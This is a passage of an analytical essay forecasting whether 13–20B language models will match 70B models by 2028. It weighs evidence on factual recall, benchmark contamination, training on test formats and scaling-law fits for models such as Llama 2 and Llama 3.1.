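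Model families differ too. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored 46.6%, and the next generation's Qwen3.5 27B scored 51.8% with fewer parameters. The mixture-of-experts models of about 30 billion parameters in the same two generations rose from 44.8% to 54.8%. Part of the gain was catching up, since the older Qwen models knew less than the line predicts for their size and the newer ones know considerably more. Google's Gemma models of similar size barely improved, from 46.5% for Gemma 3 27B to 47.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

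The Densing Law is also not fully comparable with Li's trend, because it follows the best models at each date, while Li's trend averages over all models. If only a few developers learned to store facts more efficiently, the average would improve more slowly than the best models.

### What the audit found

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the April version and reported two serious problems with it in a LessWrong post, *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several established researchers share. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name.

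The other problem was in the scoring. The April version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed often could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This lifted the average score for models below 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05 and made the line relating score to size much flatter. Li had used that line to estimate the sizes of closed models. After Benjamin and Lawrence corrected both problems, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

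In a reply to the post, Li called the paper premature and said that AI agents had produced the text, code and questions in about four days, without outside review. The July version removes the penalty for wrong answers, so the treatment of negative scores no longer matters. It also stops scoring 89 ambiguous questions, and the fit improved slightly after that change.

The trend stayed flat when Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the calculation with separate adjustments for each company and each model family, without the reference models, without the versions that reason first, and under both ways of treating negative scores. The monthly change was within 0.4 points of zero every time, compared with the 1.17 points that the Densing Law implied in that version of the calculation. They objected only to Li's statement that the flat trend falsifies the Densing Law, which they think was never meant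 to cover factual recall.

A range of 0.4 points rules out the Densing Law's pace but is too wide to settle the 70B forecast. A gain of 0.4 points a month would add 10 points by the end of 2028, about the difference between a 15B and a 70B model. Some of those checks also scored models without the floor at zero, which nearly doubles the gap between sizes, so even the highest figure may not close that gap. The July interval, with an upper end of 0.33 points a month, is the better basis for a forecast.

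### The forecast for rare facts

The gap between two model sizes is the slope times the logarithm of their ratio. With the slope of 0.149 from the 100 dated models, a 15B model trails a 70B model by 0.149 × log₁₀(70/15), or 10.0 points. Over the 25 months to the end of 2028, the central trend adds 3.3 points and the top of its interval adds 8.3.

| Size of the small model | Gap to a 70B today | Gap left at the end of 2028, central trend | Gap left, top of the interval |
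|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 8.1 points | 4.9 points | None |
| 15B | 10.0 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 13B | 10.9 points | 7.6 points | 2.6 points |

Only the most favourable combination produces a match, and the margin is almost zero. At the central rate, a 20B model would catch up in early 2032 and a 13B model in late 2033. The slope of 0.159 from the main fit would make the gaps slightly larger. The central trend adds less than 2 points by the end of 2027, so no size comes close to a match by then.

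The current 70B has few active parameters, but its recall should be as hard to match as that of a dense model with the same 74 billion total. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's main fit, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall and active parameters explained 41%. Different experts can store different facts, and the router only has to pick the right experts for each question. Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap between the two percentages is partly an artefact, because most of these models have similar active sizes, but they confirmed that a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as much as a dense one of that size. By the same logic, a sparse 15B model recalls almost as much as a dense 15B model and runs faster.

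The older 70B models have lost much less of their lead in facts than in skills. The three models Li tested with between 13 and 20 billion parameters (Phi-4, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) all scored between 43% and 44%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, did just as well with about half the parameters or fewer. Qwen2.5 72B scored 50% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 57%, so a typical 15B model would still trail Llama 3.3 70B even if it gained 8 points.

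A single unusual model could still beat the average. At the upper end of Li's 90% prediction interval, a model recalls as much as a typical model 3.2 times its size, slightly short of the 3.5 times a 20B model needs to equal a typical 70B. Qwen3.5 27B has already passed Qwen2.5 72B, which knows less than most models of its size, and an exceptional 20B model might do the same by the end of 2028. Matching Llama 3.3 70B, or a 70B model trained with the best recipe and equal care, would require a clear break from the trend.

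### A newer test with a different order

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives weaker support for a strict link between model size and knowledge. Artificial Analysis published results from December 2026 in *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Correct answers | Wrong answers as a share of those not correct | Net score |
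|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 23% | 33% | −2 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2B | 19% | 27% | −3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 17% | 29% | −6 |

The largest model scored lowest. On Li's line, a 27B model should score about 13 points higher than a 4.2B model, but here it scored 2 points lower. Ordinary scatter could produce this only if the 27B model recalled no more facts than a typical model of 8 to 13 billion parameters and the 4.2B model recalled as many. Nanbeige4.3-3B's looped design runs the same layers more than once, which adds computation but no room for facts.

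Caution about answering does not by itself explain the reversal. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question does not lower it. From the figures in the table, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B attempted about 48% of the questions, while Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-3B each attempted about 41%. The models may have declined some questions they could have answered. But among the questions each model attempted, Qwen3.8 27B was right about 41% of the time, against 46% for Nanbeige4.3-3B and 48% for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B.

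The choice of training text probably also matters. Li found that recall of a fact depends heavily on how often the training text states it. Models know the founding years of journals better than the journals' fame would predict, and the founding years of towns much worse, perhaps because a town's date may appear only in the history section of one article. A developer can get more useful facts into a small model by repeating them in the training data. Artificial Analysis describes knowledge as a relative strength of MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which also beat a 36B model on the net score (−2 against −11).

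Three models are too few to overturn a pattern found across 93, and none of them is a 70B model, so they can't be used to measure the gap between 13–20B and 70B models. They do weaken the claim that a model's size determines how much it knows. A 70B model should still know more than a smaller one trained with equal care, but a 15B model whose developer prioritized facts could know more than a larger one whose developer concentrated on coding.

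A 15B model could match the current 70B on the Intelligence Index without closing any of the gap in recall, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience has little weight in the index.

### Can search replace memory?

Many users will not care whether a model remembers a town's founding year if it can look the year up. Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, works well for the facts that models forget. According to Li, a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues showed that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts where a model's own memory fails. A search can easily find a date that appears in only one encyclopaedia article, even though such a date is hard for a model to learn in training.

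Parameters are also an inefficient place to keep facts. The 55 billion parameters that a dense 70B model has beyond a 15B model take up 27.5 GB in 4-bit form, and the chip has to read all of them from fast memory for every token. A searchable collection of documents can sit on an ordinary disk, and the software reads only the passages it needs. The owner can also update the collection without retraining the model.

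Search helps only if something triggers it, and small models often answer wrongly instead of admitting they do not know. On the fifth tier of Li's test, gpt-oss-20b answered 89% of the questions wrongly and Phi-4 78%, compared with 25% for Qwen2.5 72B and 9% for Llama 3.3 70B. A program that searched only when gpt-oss-20b expressed doubt would seldom search. Training can fix this even in a small model, since Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered only 3% of the same questions wrongly and declined nearly all the rest. A developer can also make the program search every time, but this uses more tokens and takes longer.

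Search is a weaker substitute for stored facts when the user doesn't know to ask for them. A programmer may describe a problem without knowing that an existing library solves it, or a patient may list symptoms without naming the rare disease that connects them. A model that has stored the connection can mention it immediately, while one that hasn't must search broadly enough to find it and then recognise the relevant result. Doing so depends partly on reasoning, which is improving quickly in small models, so their disadvantage should shrink but not disappear.

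If both models can search, a 13–20B model could plausibly answer direct factual questions as well as a 70B model by 2028, because both would read the same documents. The forecast gap in factual recall remains in tests without tools, or on a laptop with no connection and no local collection of documents.

Good search tools could even widen that gap. One commenter on Benjamin and Lawrence's post doubted that it would be worthwhile to train models on the rarest facts at all, when the same capacity could be used for what they learn from synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If developers of small models leave those facts out, rare-fact recall at 15 billion parameters could fall by 2028 even as the models become more useful.

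## The case for doubt: benchmark scores overstate the gain

Li disputes the Densing Law only for stored facts. Other critics also doubt the measured gains in reasoning, mathematics and programming. They argue that much of the measured rise in capability per parameter comes from developers getting better at preparing models for tests. If so, a 15B model could reach a 70B model's scores in 2028 and still do worse on new problems.

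### Three routes to a higher score

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from much of the web, so test questions and their answers can leak into the training data. A model that has memorised an answer scores the point without solving the problem. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained small, old models on public test sets. A version of T5, which Google released in 2019, scored 97.2% on MMLU, while the best model on the HELM Lite leaderboard scored 80.9%. Because the leakage was deliberate, the experiment shows how badly it can distort a score but doesn't measure how often it happens.

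Developers can also train a model on a test's format without using its questions. MMLU questions have four lettered options, and a model trained only on ordinary text may fail to pick the right letter even when it has learned the answer. Training on similar questions from other sources fixes this. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard such training as legitimate and find signs of it in technical reports from late 2023 onwards. The pretraining data for Qwen 1.5 included examples of instructions and answers. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining text for StableLM 2 to resemble question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

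The third route is selective reporting. A developer decides which benchmarks to publish, which version of the model to test and how to word the prompts. HumanEval, one of the five tests behind the Densing Law, has only 164 problems. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 60% on such problems. With 164 problems, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 164), or 3.8 points. If the five scores varied independently, the best would average 4.4 points above the true rate. The actual inflation is smaller, because all five versions are tested on the same problems. But Xiao's team took scores from developers' own reports where it could, so its density estimates include any such inflation.

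### Scores on fresh questions

A simple check for leakage is to write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes such a test, for which annotators wrote GSM1k to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set of school word problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K (public) | GSM1k (new) | Change |
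|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 67B | 61.5% | 52.2% | −9.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 49.9% | 44.2% | −5.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 7B | 54.1% | 46.4% | −7.7 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 56.9% | 49.5% | −7.4 |

Two of the small models, Phi-2 and Gemma 7B, matched or beat Llama 2 70B on the public questions but trailed it on the new ones. Phi-2 went from 3.1 points ahead to 2.1 behind, and Gemma 7B went from level to 5.2 points behind.

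The losses depend more on the developer than on the size of the model. DeepSeek's 67B model lost more than any small model in the table. Among fourteen dense models that scored between 46% and 62% on GSM8K, the eight with 13 billion parameters or fewer lost about 7 points on average, and the six with 67 billion or more lost about 5.5. A difference this small across so few models could easily be chance. The new problems may also be slightly harder, so not every lost point is a sign of leakage. The paper describes the Mistral and Phi models as overfit and finds little or no evidence of overfitting in others.

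Estimates of leakage in MMLU vary with the method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 of its questions and found that 13.8% had leaked, which added an estimated 3.0 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the subject area. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to their subject indirectly, six models' scores fell by an average of 7.0 points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics. Indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone, so leakage probably explains only part of that drop. A third method, which tests whether a model can fill in a hidden part of a question, flagged 72.5% of cases.

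Newer tests may be less affected by leaked questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* looked for inflated scores among leading models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, and found no clear evidence of them. A few points gained from leaked questions can decide whether a small model appears to match a large one, but training on the test format seems to have had a bigger effect.

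### What equal practice does to the trend

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured that effect by giving every model the same practice. They took 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them by whether their training came before or after November 2023. They estimated the computation that went into each model's pretraining as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and then fitted this formula to the scores:

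A = r + k × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and k is how fast accuracy then rises with computation. The last variable is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computation.

That lead was initially 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested it on MMLU again. For GSM8K, they did the same with about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement came from the older models, some of which had scored at about chance level the first time.

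The team reached the same conclusion when it changed the test format. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a cloze format, which shows the model no lettered options and takes the answer it rates as the most probable continuation. The team ran both tests, and MMLU, with and without lettered options.

| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap, lettered options | Gap, lettered options after equal practice |
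|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The newer models led only when questions came with lettered options, so most of their lead was probably skill at multiple choice. If they had memorised leaked questions, they should have done better without the options too. This also weakens the evidence from MMLU that models are shrinking, such as the 142-fold reduction in size that Stanford HAI reports.

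The team also drew two lines through the best scores at each level of computation, one with the newer models and one without. After the models had equal practice, the area between the lines shrank to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. If a sixfold reduction applied directly to the Densing Law, the doubling time would stretch from 3.5 months to 21, and even a 20B model would not match the best-recipe 70B until early 2030.

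That calculation would be a mistake, though, because the study compares models at equal training computation, while the Densing Law is about parameter count. A developer can put the same computation into a smaller model by training it on more text. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took nearly as much computation as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it closely matches the older model with less than an eighth of the parameters. The correction therefore removes most of the apparent progress at a given amount of computation, but the number of parameters needed for a given score still fell, mainly because developers trained small models on more text.

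The sample ends in mid-2024, but *Prescriptive Scaling* covers models up to March 2025. It tracked the best score that post-trained models reached at each level of pretraining computation. That score barely changed on four of six tests (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning problems). This fits the earlier result, since most of the top post-trained models have presumably had plenty of training on test formats. On the hardest level of MATH, however, the best score kept rising at equal computation. Progress in mathematics may therefore reflect more than test preparation, unless developers also prepared their models more heavily for mathematics tests.

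Comparing two models from the same developer is another way to keep preparation roughly equal. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for six developers on four medical benchmarks. The larger model led by 8.7 points on average, by 10.8 on MedMCQA and by 1.3 on PubMedQA. In one comparison, two of the smaller models were 24.4 points apart, which is more than any of them trailed the larger model from the same developer. Some of the models are closed and their sizes are unpublished, so these gaps can't be converted into differences in parameter count. The results suggest that a small model's score depends at least as much on who trained it, and how, as on its size.

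### Weak points in the Densing Law's method

Benjamin and Lawrence, who checked Li's work on factual recall, also call the Densing Law "very suspect". In footnotes to their post, they object to its tiny in-house reference models, confounders that Xiao's team did not control for, and statistical choices that make the result look more significant. They give no details, but the law's formulas show how much some of these problems could matter.

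The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B, with a density of about 3, has an effective size of about 27 billion, so Xiao's team extrapolated its curve to 34 times the size of the largest reference model. The team's correct predictions for two much larger models tested only the step from loss to score, not the step from loss to parameters, which depends on the exponent α. For models of equal size, the estimated doubling time is proportional to α. If α for large models were 20% higher than the fitted value, the doubling time would be 4.2 months instead of 3.5. For a 13B model not to match today's 70B models by the end of 2028, α would have to be about three times the fitted value.

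The conversion from score to loss is least reliable near the ends of the sigmoid. If p is how far a score has climbed from the floor to the ceiling, as a fraction, a small error in the score changes the estimated loss in proportion to

1 / (p(1 − p))

Inverting a logistic curve multiplies a small score error by about 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the height on the curve. This factor is 4 at 50% and 21 at 5% or 95%, so the same error distorts the estimate about five times as much near either end as in the middle. The first Llama models, where the trend starts, had low scores and little practice with test formats, so the method may have underrated them. If their true density was twice the estimate, the trend contains one doubling too many.

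Following only the best model at each date has a similar effect. A model with an inflated score can hold the record until another model beats it. Because each record must exceed the last, the points also rise by construction, which makes the close fit (R² of about 0.93) less impressive than it looks. And as developers release more models, luck tends to inflate the top score more. If luck and test preparation typically changed a model's measured density by a factor of 1.5, the best of 50 equally good models would appear about 1.6 times as dense as the best of 5, a difference of 0.6 doublings. Still, the forecast is about whether any 13–20B model will match a 70B, so the best model is the right one to follow, provided its score is sound.

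Correcting for all three errors slows the implied rate of doubling. The law implies 7.4 doublings in 26 months. Subtracting one for the underrated starting point and 0.6 for the growing number of models leaves 5.8, or one every 4.5 months. Allowing for a 20% error in α lengthens that to 5.4 months. At that rate, a 20B model would match the best-recipe 70B in autumn 2027, and a 13B model would do so around the turn of 2028. The sizes of the errors are guesses, but they would have to be much larger to overturn the forecast for the end of 2028.

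The fixed amount of reference training is harder to allow for. Because it stays at 1 trillion tokens, training a model for longer raises its measured density. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law might just reflect "ever more compute being spent on smaller models". That would hardly matter to someone with a 16 GB laptop, because a model takes up the same memory however long it was trained. But a forecast would then depend on developers continuing to lengthen training.

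The formula for effective size can also exaggerate gains. Its term bD₀⁻ᵝ is the loss an infinitely large reference model would have after training on 1 trillion tokens. A real model trained on far more text can approach that loss, and its effective size then tends towards infinity. If the term is 0.20 and α is 0.3, a fall in loss from 0.30 to 0.25 multiplies the effective size by ten, and a further fall of just 0.025 does so again. If the densest recent models are close to this limit, part of the exponential growth comes from the formula.

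Xiao's team anticipated some of the criticism. The team chose base models to keep out the effects of post-training data but acknowledged, citing Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, that many developers now put such data into pretraining, which makes the densities inaccurate. In the 2024 version, the team left the correction to future work and proposed using newly written tests. They also suggested that, as models reason for longer, researchers should measure density by the computation used to answer.

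The journal version used the same public benchmarks for its main fit, and Tsinghua University's account of it doesn't mention any tests filtered for leaks. The 3.5-month doubling time therefore still includes any gains from test preparation.

### When an index moved to private questions

A change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026 offers a rough test of how much public benchmarks overstate the ability of some models. Version 5.0 is the first in which most of the index (60%) comes from tests whose questions or answers Artificial Analysis keeps private. With this change, the gap between the leading closed model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its weights were not yet public. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the leader.

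Sceptics can argue that the open models lost ground because developers could prepare them for the old public questions but not for the new private ones. But Artificial Analysis also replaced easier tests with harder ones, many of which involve long tasks with tools. Harder tests can widen a gap even if no questions have leaked. On the logistic curves of item response theory, the same difference in ability can produce scores of 95% and 92% on an easy test and about 58% and 46% on a harder one.

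Results for individual tests do not follow the line between public and private.

| Test | Leading closed model | Leading open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 34% | 29 points |
| CritPt, hard subset | 72% | 45% | 27 points |
| FrontierCode | 46% | 28% | 18 points |

Private questions do not explain the pattern, because the gaps are wider on the other two tests than on CritPt's hard subset and FrontierCode, whose questions Artificial Analysis describes as private. Tool use does not explain it either. HLE-Diamond has the widest gap and consists of expert questions rather than long tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

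A better control is to compare one model's scores at different effort settings, which change how much it reasons before answering. Both settings use the same trained model, so leakage is unlikely to widen the difference between their scores. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5's spread from lowest to highest effort grew from 20 points in version 4.3 of the benchmark to 29 in version 5.0, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. If harder tests stretched the gap between open and closed models by the same factors, a 3-point gap would have grown to roughly 4 to 6 points. Something else must explain the remaining 6 to 8 points, possibly preparation for public tests or a real weakness of open models on the new kinds of task.

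Exposure to published questions probably added little to models' scores on AA-Omniscience, the factual test. When Artificial Analysis revised the test, it removed the questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. Models' net scores fell by 2 points on average, and the median change was only 0.6. Removing the easy questions would have lowered scores even if models had never seen the published ones.

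The forecast depends on how small open models compare with larger open ones, which none of these comparisons tests. The 13–20B models and the current 70B are all open-weight, and their developers have similar reasons to prepare them for public tests. If preparation raises both scores equally, it doesn't change the gap between them. The effect is least likely to be equal in comparisons with Llama 2 70B, which finished training before the practices of late 2023 spread. A small model that beats it on MMLU or GSM8K may have gained several points from practice, as Phi-2 did. Testing both models on private questions would remove the help from leaked answers, and giving both the same practice first would remove most of the advantage from knowing the test format.

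## How an 8B model caught Llama 2 70B, and whether that can be repeated

Small models have improved through practice with test formats, longer training and better methods. Longer training has a limit that researchers can estimate, while better methods may keep coming, so a forecast for 2028 depends on how much each of these two has contributed. People most often extrapolate from Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024. The smaller model only partly matched the larger one. A full match would have meant halving the parameter count 3.1 times in 12 months, or once every 3.8 months, which is close to the Densing Law's pace.

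### Behind in language, ahead in mathematics

Meta's model card for Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, includes scores for Llama 2 70B. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the card for the model's successor, covers the same eleven tests. The table compares the base models. Its last column estimates how large a Llama 2 model would need to be to match the 8B model's score, by interpolating between the 7B, 13B and 70B versions on a logarithmic scale.

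| Test | Content | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 size with the 8B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 73.1 | 75.0 | Over 70B |
| BBH | Reasoning puzzles | 65.7 | 64.2 | 61B |
| MMLU | Academic questions | 69.7 | 66.7 | 51B |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 85.3 | 79.7 | 41B |
| CommonSenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 78.7 | 75.0 | 40B |
| AGIEval | Human entrance exams | 54.8 | 47.8 | 34B |
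| DROP | Reading with arithmetic | 70.2 | 59.5 | 29B |
| SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 82.6 | 77.0 | 29B |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.8 | 75.7 | 14B |
| QuAC | Questions in a conversation | 49.4 | 44.9 | 13B |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 87.5 | 77.6 | 11B |

The 8B's Winogrande score comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the series. The model card gives 60.5, which is far out of line with Llama 3 8B's 76.1.

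The 8B trailed on ten of the eleven tests, by an average of 5 points across all eleven. On the median test it did as well as a 34B Llama 2, which is 4.2 times its size. That is 2.1 halvings of model size in a year, or one every 5.8 months, which is slower than the Densing Law but fast enough for the 2028 forecast. Results varied widely between tests: the 8B nearly equalled the 70B on reasoning puzzles, but an 11B Llama 2 would have matched it on trivia, as Li's argument about stored facts would predict.

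The 8B model did better in mathematics and programming. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports scores for the 70B base model of 29.9 on HumanEval and 56.8 on GSM8K. Its reported average of 35.2 across GSM8K and MATH implies about 14 on MATH.

| Test | Llama 2 70B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 2 70B, post-trained | Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.7 | 66.7 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
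| HumanEval | 29.9 | 37.2 | 25.6 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.8 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 84.5 |
| MATH | About 14 | 20.3 | 11.6 | 51.9 |

The 8B was therefore already level or ahead in these subjects before post-training. Its lead on MATH is larger than the margin of error, but its lead on HumanEval is within the margin, which is 7.4 points because the test is so short. After post-training, the 8B was far ahead on all four tests.

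Some of that final lead reflects how little Llama 2's post-training did for its test scores. Touvron and colleagues post-trained Llama 2 70B to be a helpful and safe chat model, and its MMLU score fell by 17 points in the process. If it had kept its base score, the two models would have tied on MMLU. The leads in mathematics and programming are too large to explain this way. The MATH prompts also differed, with four worked examples for Llama 2 and none for Llama 3.1, but Llama 3 8B scored about 30 with either prompt, so the difference probably matters little.

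### The small model was not cheaper to train

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust it takes about four more operations. Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needed about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 15 trillion, needed about 7.2 × 10²³, or 86% as many. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts Llama 2's training data at 1.8 trillion tokens, which would make the two totals almost equal.

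The 8B model probably took more computing to train than Llama 2 70B. Meta used 1.46 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s to train it. Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million GPU-hours (Touvron et al.), but on the older A100, which is about a third as fast.

Meta had therefore used a 70B model's training computation on an 8B model. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2 70B, which is not far from the 20 or so that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Llama 3's tokens are also longer, averaging 3.94 characters of English against 3.17 for Llama 2, so the 8B model was trained on about nine times as much text as Llama 2 70B.

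Llama 2 70B was also easy to catch because it was undertrained. Touvron and colleagues noted that its loss was still falling when training stopped. Meta then trained a new 70B model on the same 15 trillion tokens as the 8B, and the gap reopened. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B leads the 8B by 13 points on MMLU, 12 on TriviaQA, 17 on BBH and 20 on DROP. The best-recipe 70B in the 2028 forecast resembles this newer model, so a small model can't overtake it merely by being trained for longer than the 70B was.

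### How far more data can go

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, provide a way to estimate what longer training can achieve. They refitted a formula that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022 with a 70B model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss on ordinary text. The size and data terms work as in the Densing Law's loss formula and together make up the reducible loss. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The refitted constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With unlimited data, the data term vanishes but the size term remains.

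| Model | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 2 trillion | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0.147 |
| 8B | 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 0.205 |
| 70B | 15 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.113 |
| 15B | 15 trillion | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| 15B | 100 trillion | 0.139 | 0.016 | 0.155 |
| 13B | Unlimited | 0.146 | 0 | 0.146 |
| 15B | Unlimited | 0.139 | 0 | 0.139 |
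| 20B | Unlimited | 0.126 | 0 | 0.126 |

With a fixed recipe, no 13–20B model reaches the 0.113 of a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even with unlimited data, a model would need about 27 billion parameters to reach it. A 13B model with unlimited data would only just match Llama 2 70B.

By the formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens should have the same loss as a 15B model trained on 2 trillion, so extra data accounts for about 0.9 halvings. The base models' median gain was 2.1 halvings, so a little over half of it must have come from other changes between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, possibly including more practice with test formats. On tests of trivia, conversational questions and pronouns, the 8B did no better than a Llama 2 of 11 to 14 billion parameters, so extra data alone could explain those results.

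### How far to trust the formula

The data-only limit depends on which constants one uses. With DeepMind's original constants, a 15B model trained on unlimited data has a reducible loss of 0.144, lower than the 0.158 of a 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues give good reasons to prefer the constants from their refit. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The original constants also imply that training makes the best use of computation at about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit and DeepMind's two other methods give about 20.

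Even with the original constants, the limit is practically out of reach. A 15B model would need about 5,000 trillion tokens to catch up, more than 300 times what Meta used for Llama 3. A 20B model would need about 460 trillion.

The refit has weaknesses too. Besiroglu's team had to read 240 data points off a published graph, and their estimate of the constant B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half the estimate itself. DeepMind's experiments used at most 500 billion tokens, so applying the formula to 15 trillion means extrapolating to 30 times the largest amount tested.

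A more basic problem is that the formula treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of training runs, one with 404 combinations of model size and data and the other with 134. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the sum of the separate effects. The standard formula cannot represent this, so its errors are largest for small models with a great deal of data and for large models with little. Their alternative adds one exponent, k:

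L = (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. For training runs longer than those used in the fit, the Chinchilla formula missed the measured loss by 1.4% to 2.0% on average, and the new one by 0.6% to 0.9%. A 2% error in a loss of about 1.95 is 0.04, which is larger than the 0.026 gap in the table between a 15B model with unlimited data and a well-trained 70B, so the Chinchilla formula is too imprecise to settle a close case. But if extra data helps large models more than small ones, as the interaction suggests, the formula probably overestimates how well small models do after very long training, and the true limit is stricter.

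Other reviews of the field give mixed support. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice on how to divide a training budget between model size and data, but that advice concerns models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Llama 3.1 8B. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can significantly change the conclusions.

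The formula also assumes that the extra text is as good as the original training text, and it predicts average loss rather than skill. A model can improve at mathematics without becoming much better at predicting news articles. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, longer training alone cannot bring 13–20B models level with today's 70B models by 2028, and most of the gain has to come from better recipes.

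### What better recipes consist of

"Recipe" here means everything about training except model size and the amount of data. The best-recipe 70B already uses all the methods of late 2026, so those methods help a small model catch up only if they work better at small sizes. Gains from methods developed in 2027 and 2028 count in full toward closing the gap, because the 70B doesn't use them.

Data selection was Meta's main improvement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the gains over Llama 2 primarily to better and more varied data and a larger scale of training, with little change in architecture. Meta removed duplicate pages, documents and lines, then used small classifiers to pick the best of the remaining text. It trained one classifier on the Llama 2 chat model's judgments of which web pages met a written description of quality. Others found pages with code or mathematical reasoning.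 The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. This mixture may explain why the 8B model caught up in mathematics and code before it caught up in trivia.

One of Meta's experiments suggests that carefully chosen data can help small models more than large ones. When Meta added practice problems from two math tests, GSM8K and MATH, near the end of pretraining, Llama 3 8B improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. The 405B model barely improved, presumably because it could already solve such problems without specific practice. Meta left these problems out of the released models' training data, so they don't account for the released 8B model's scores.

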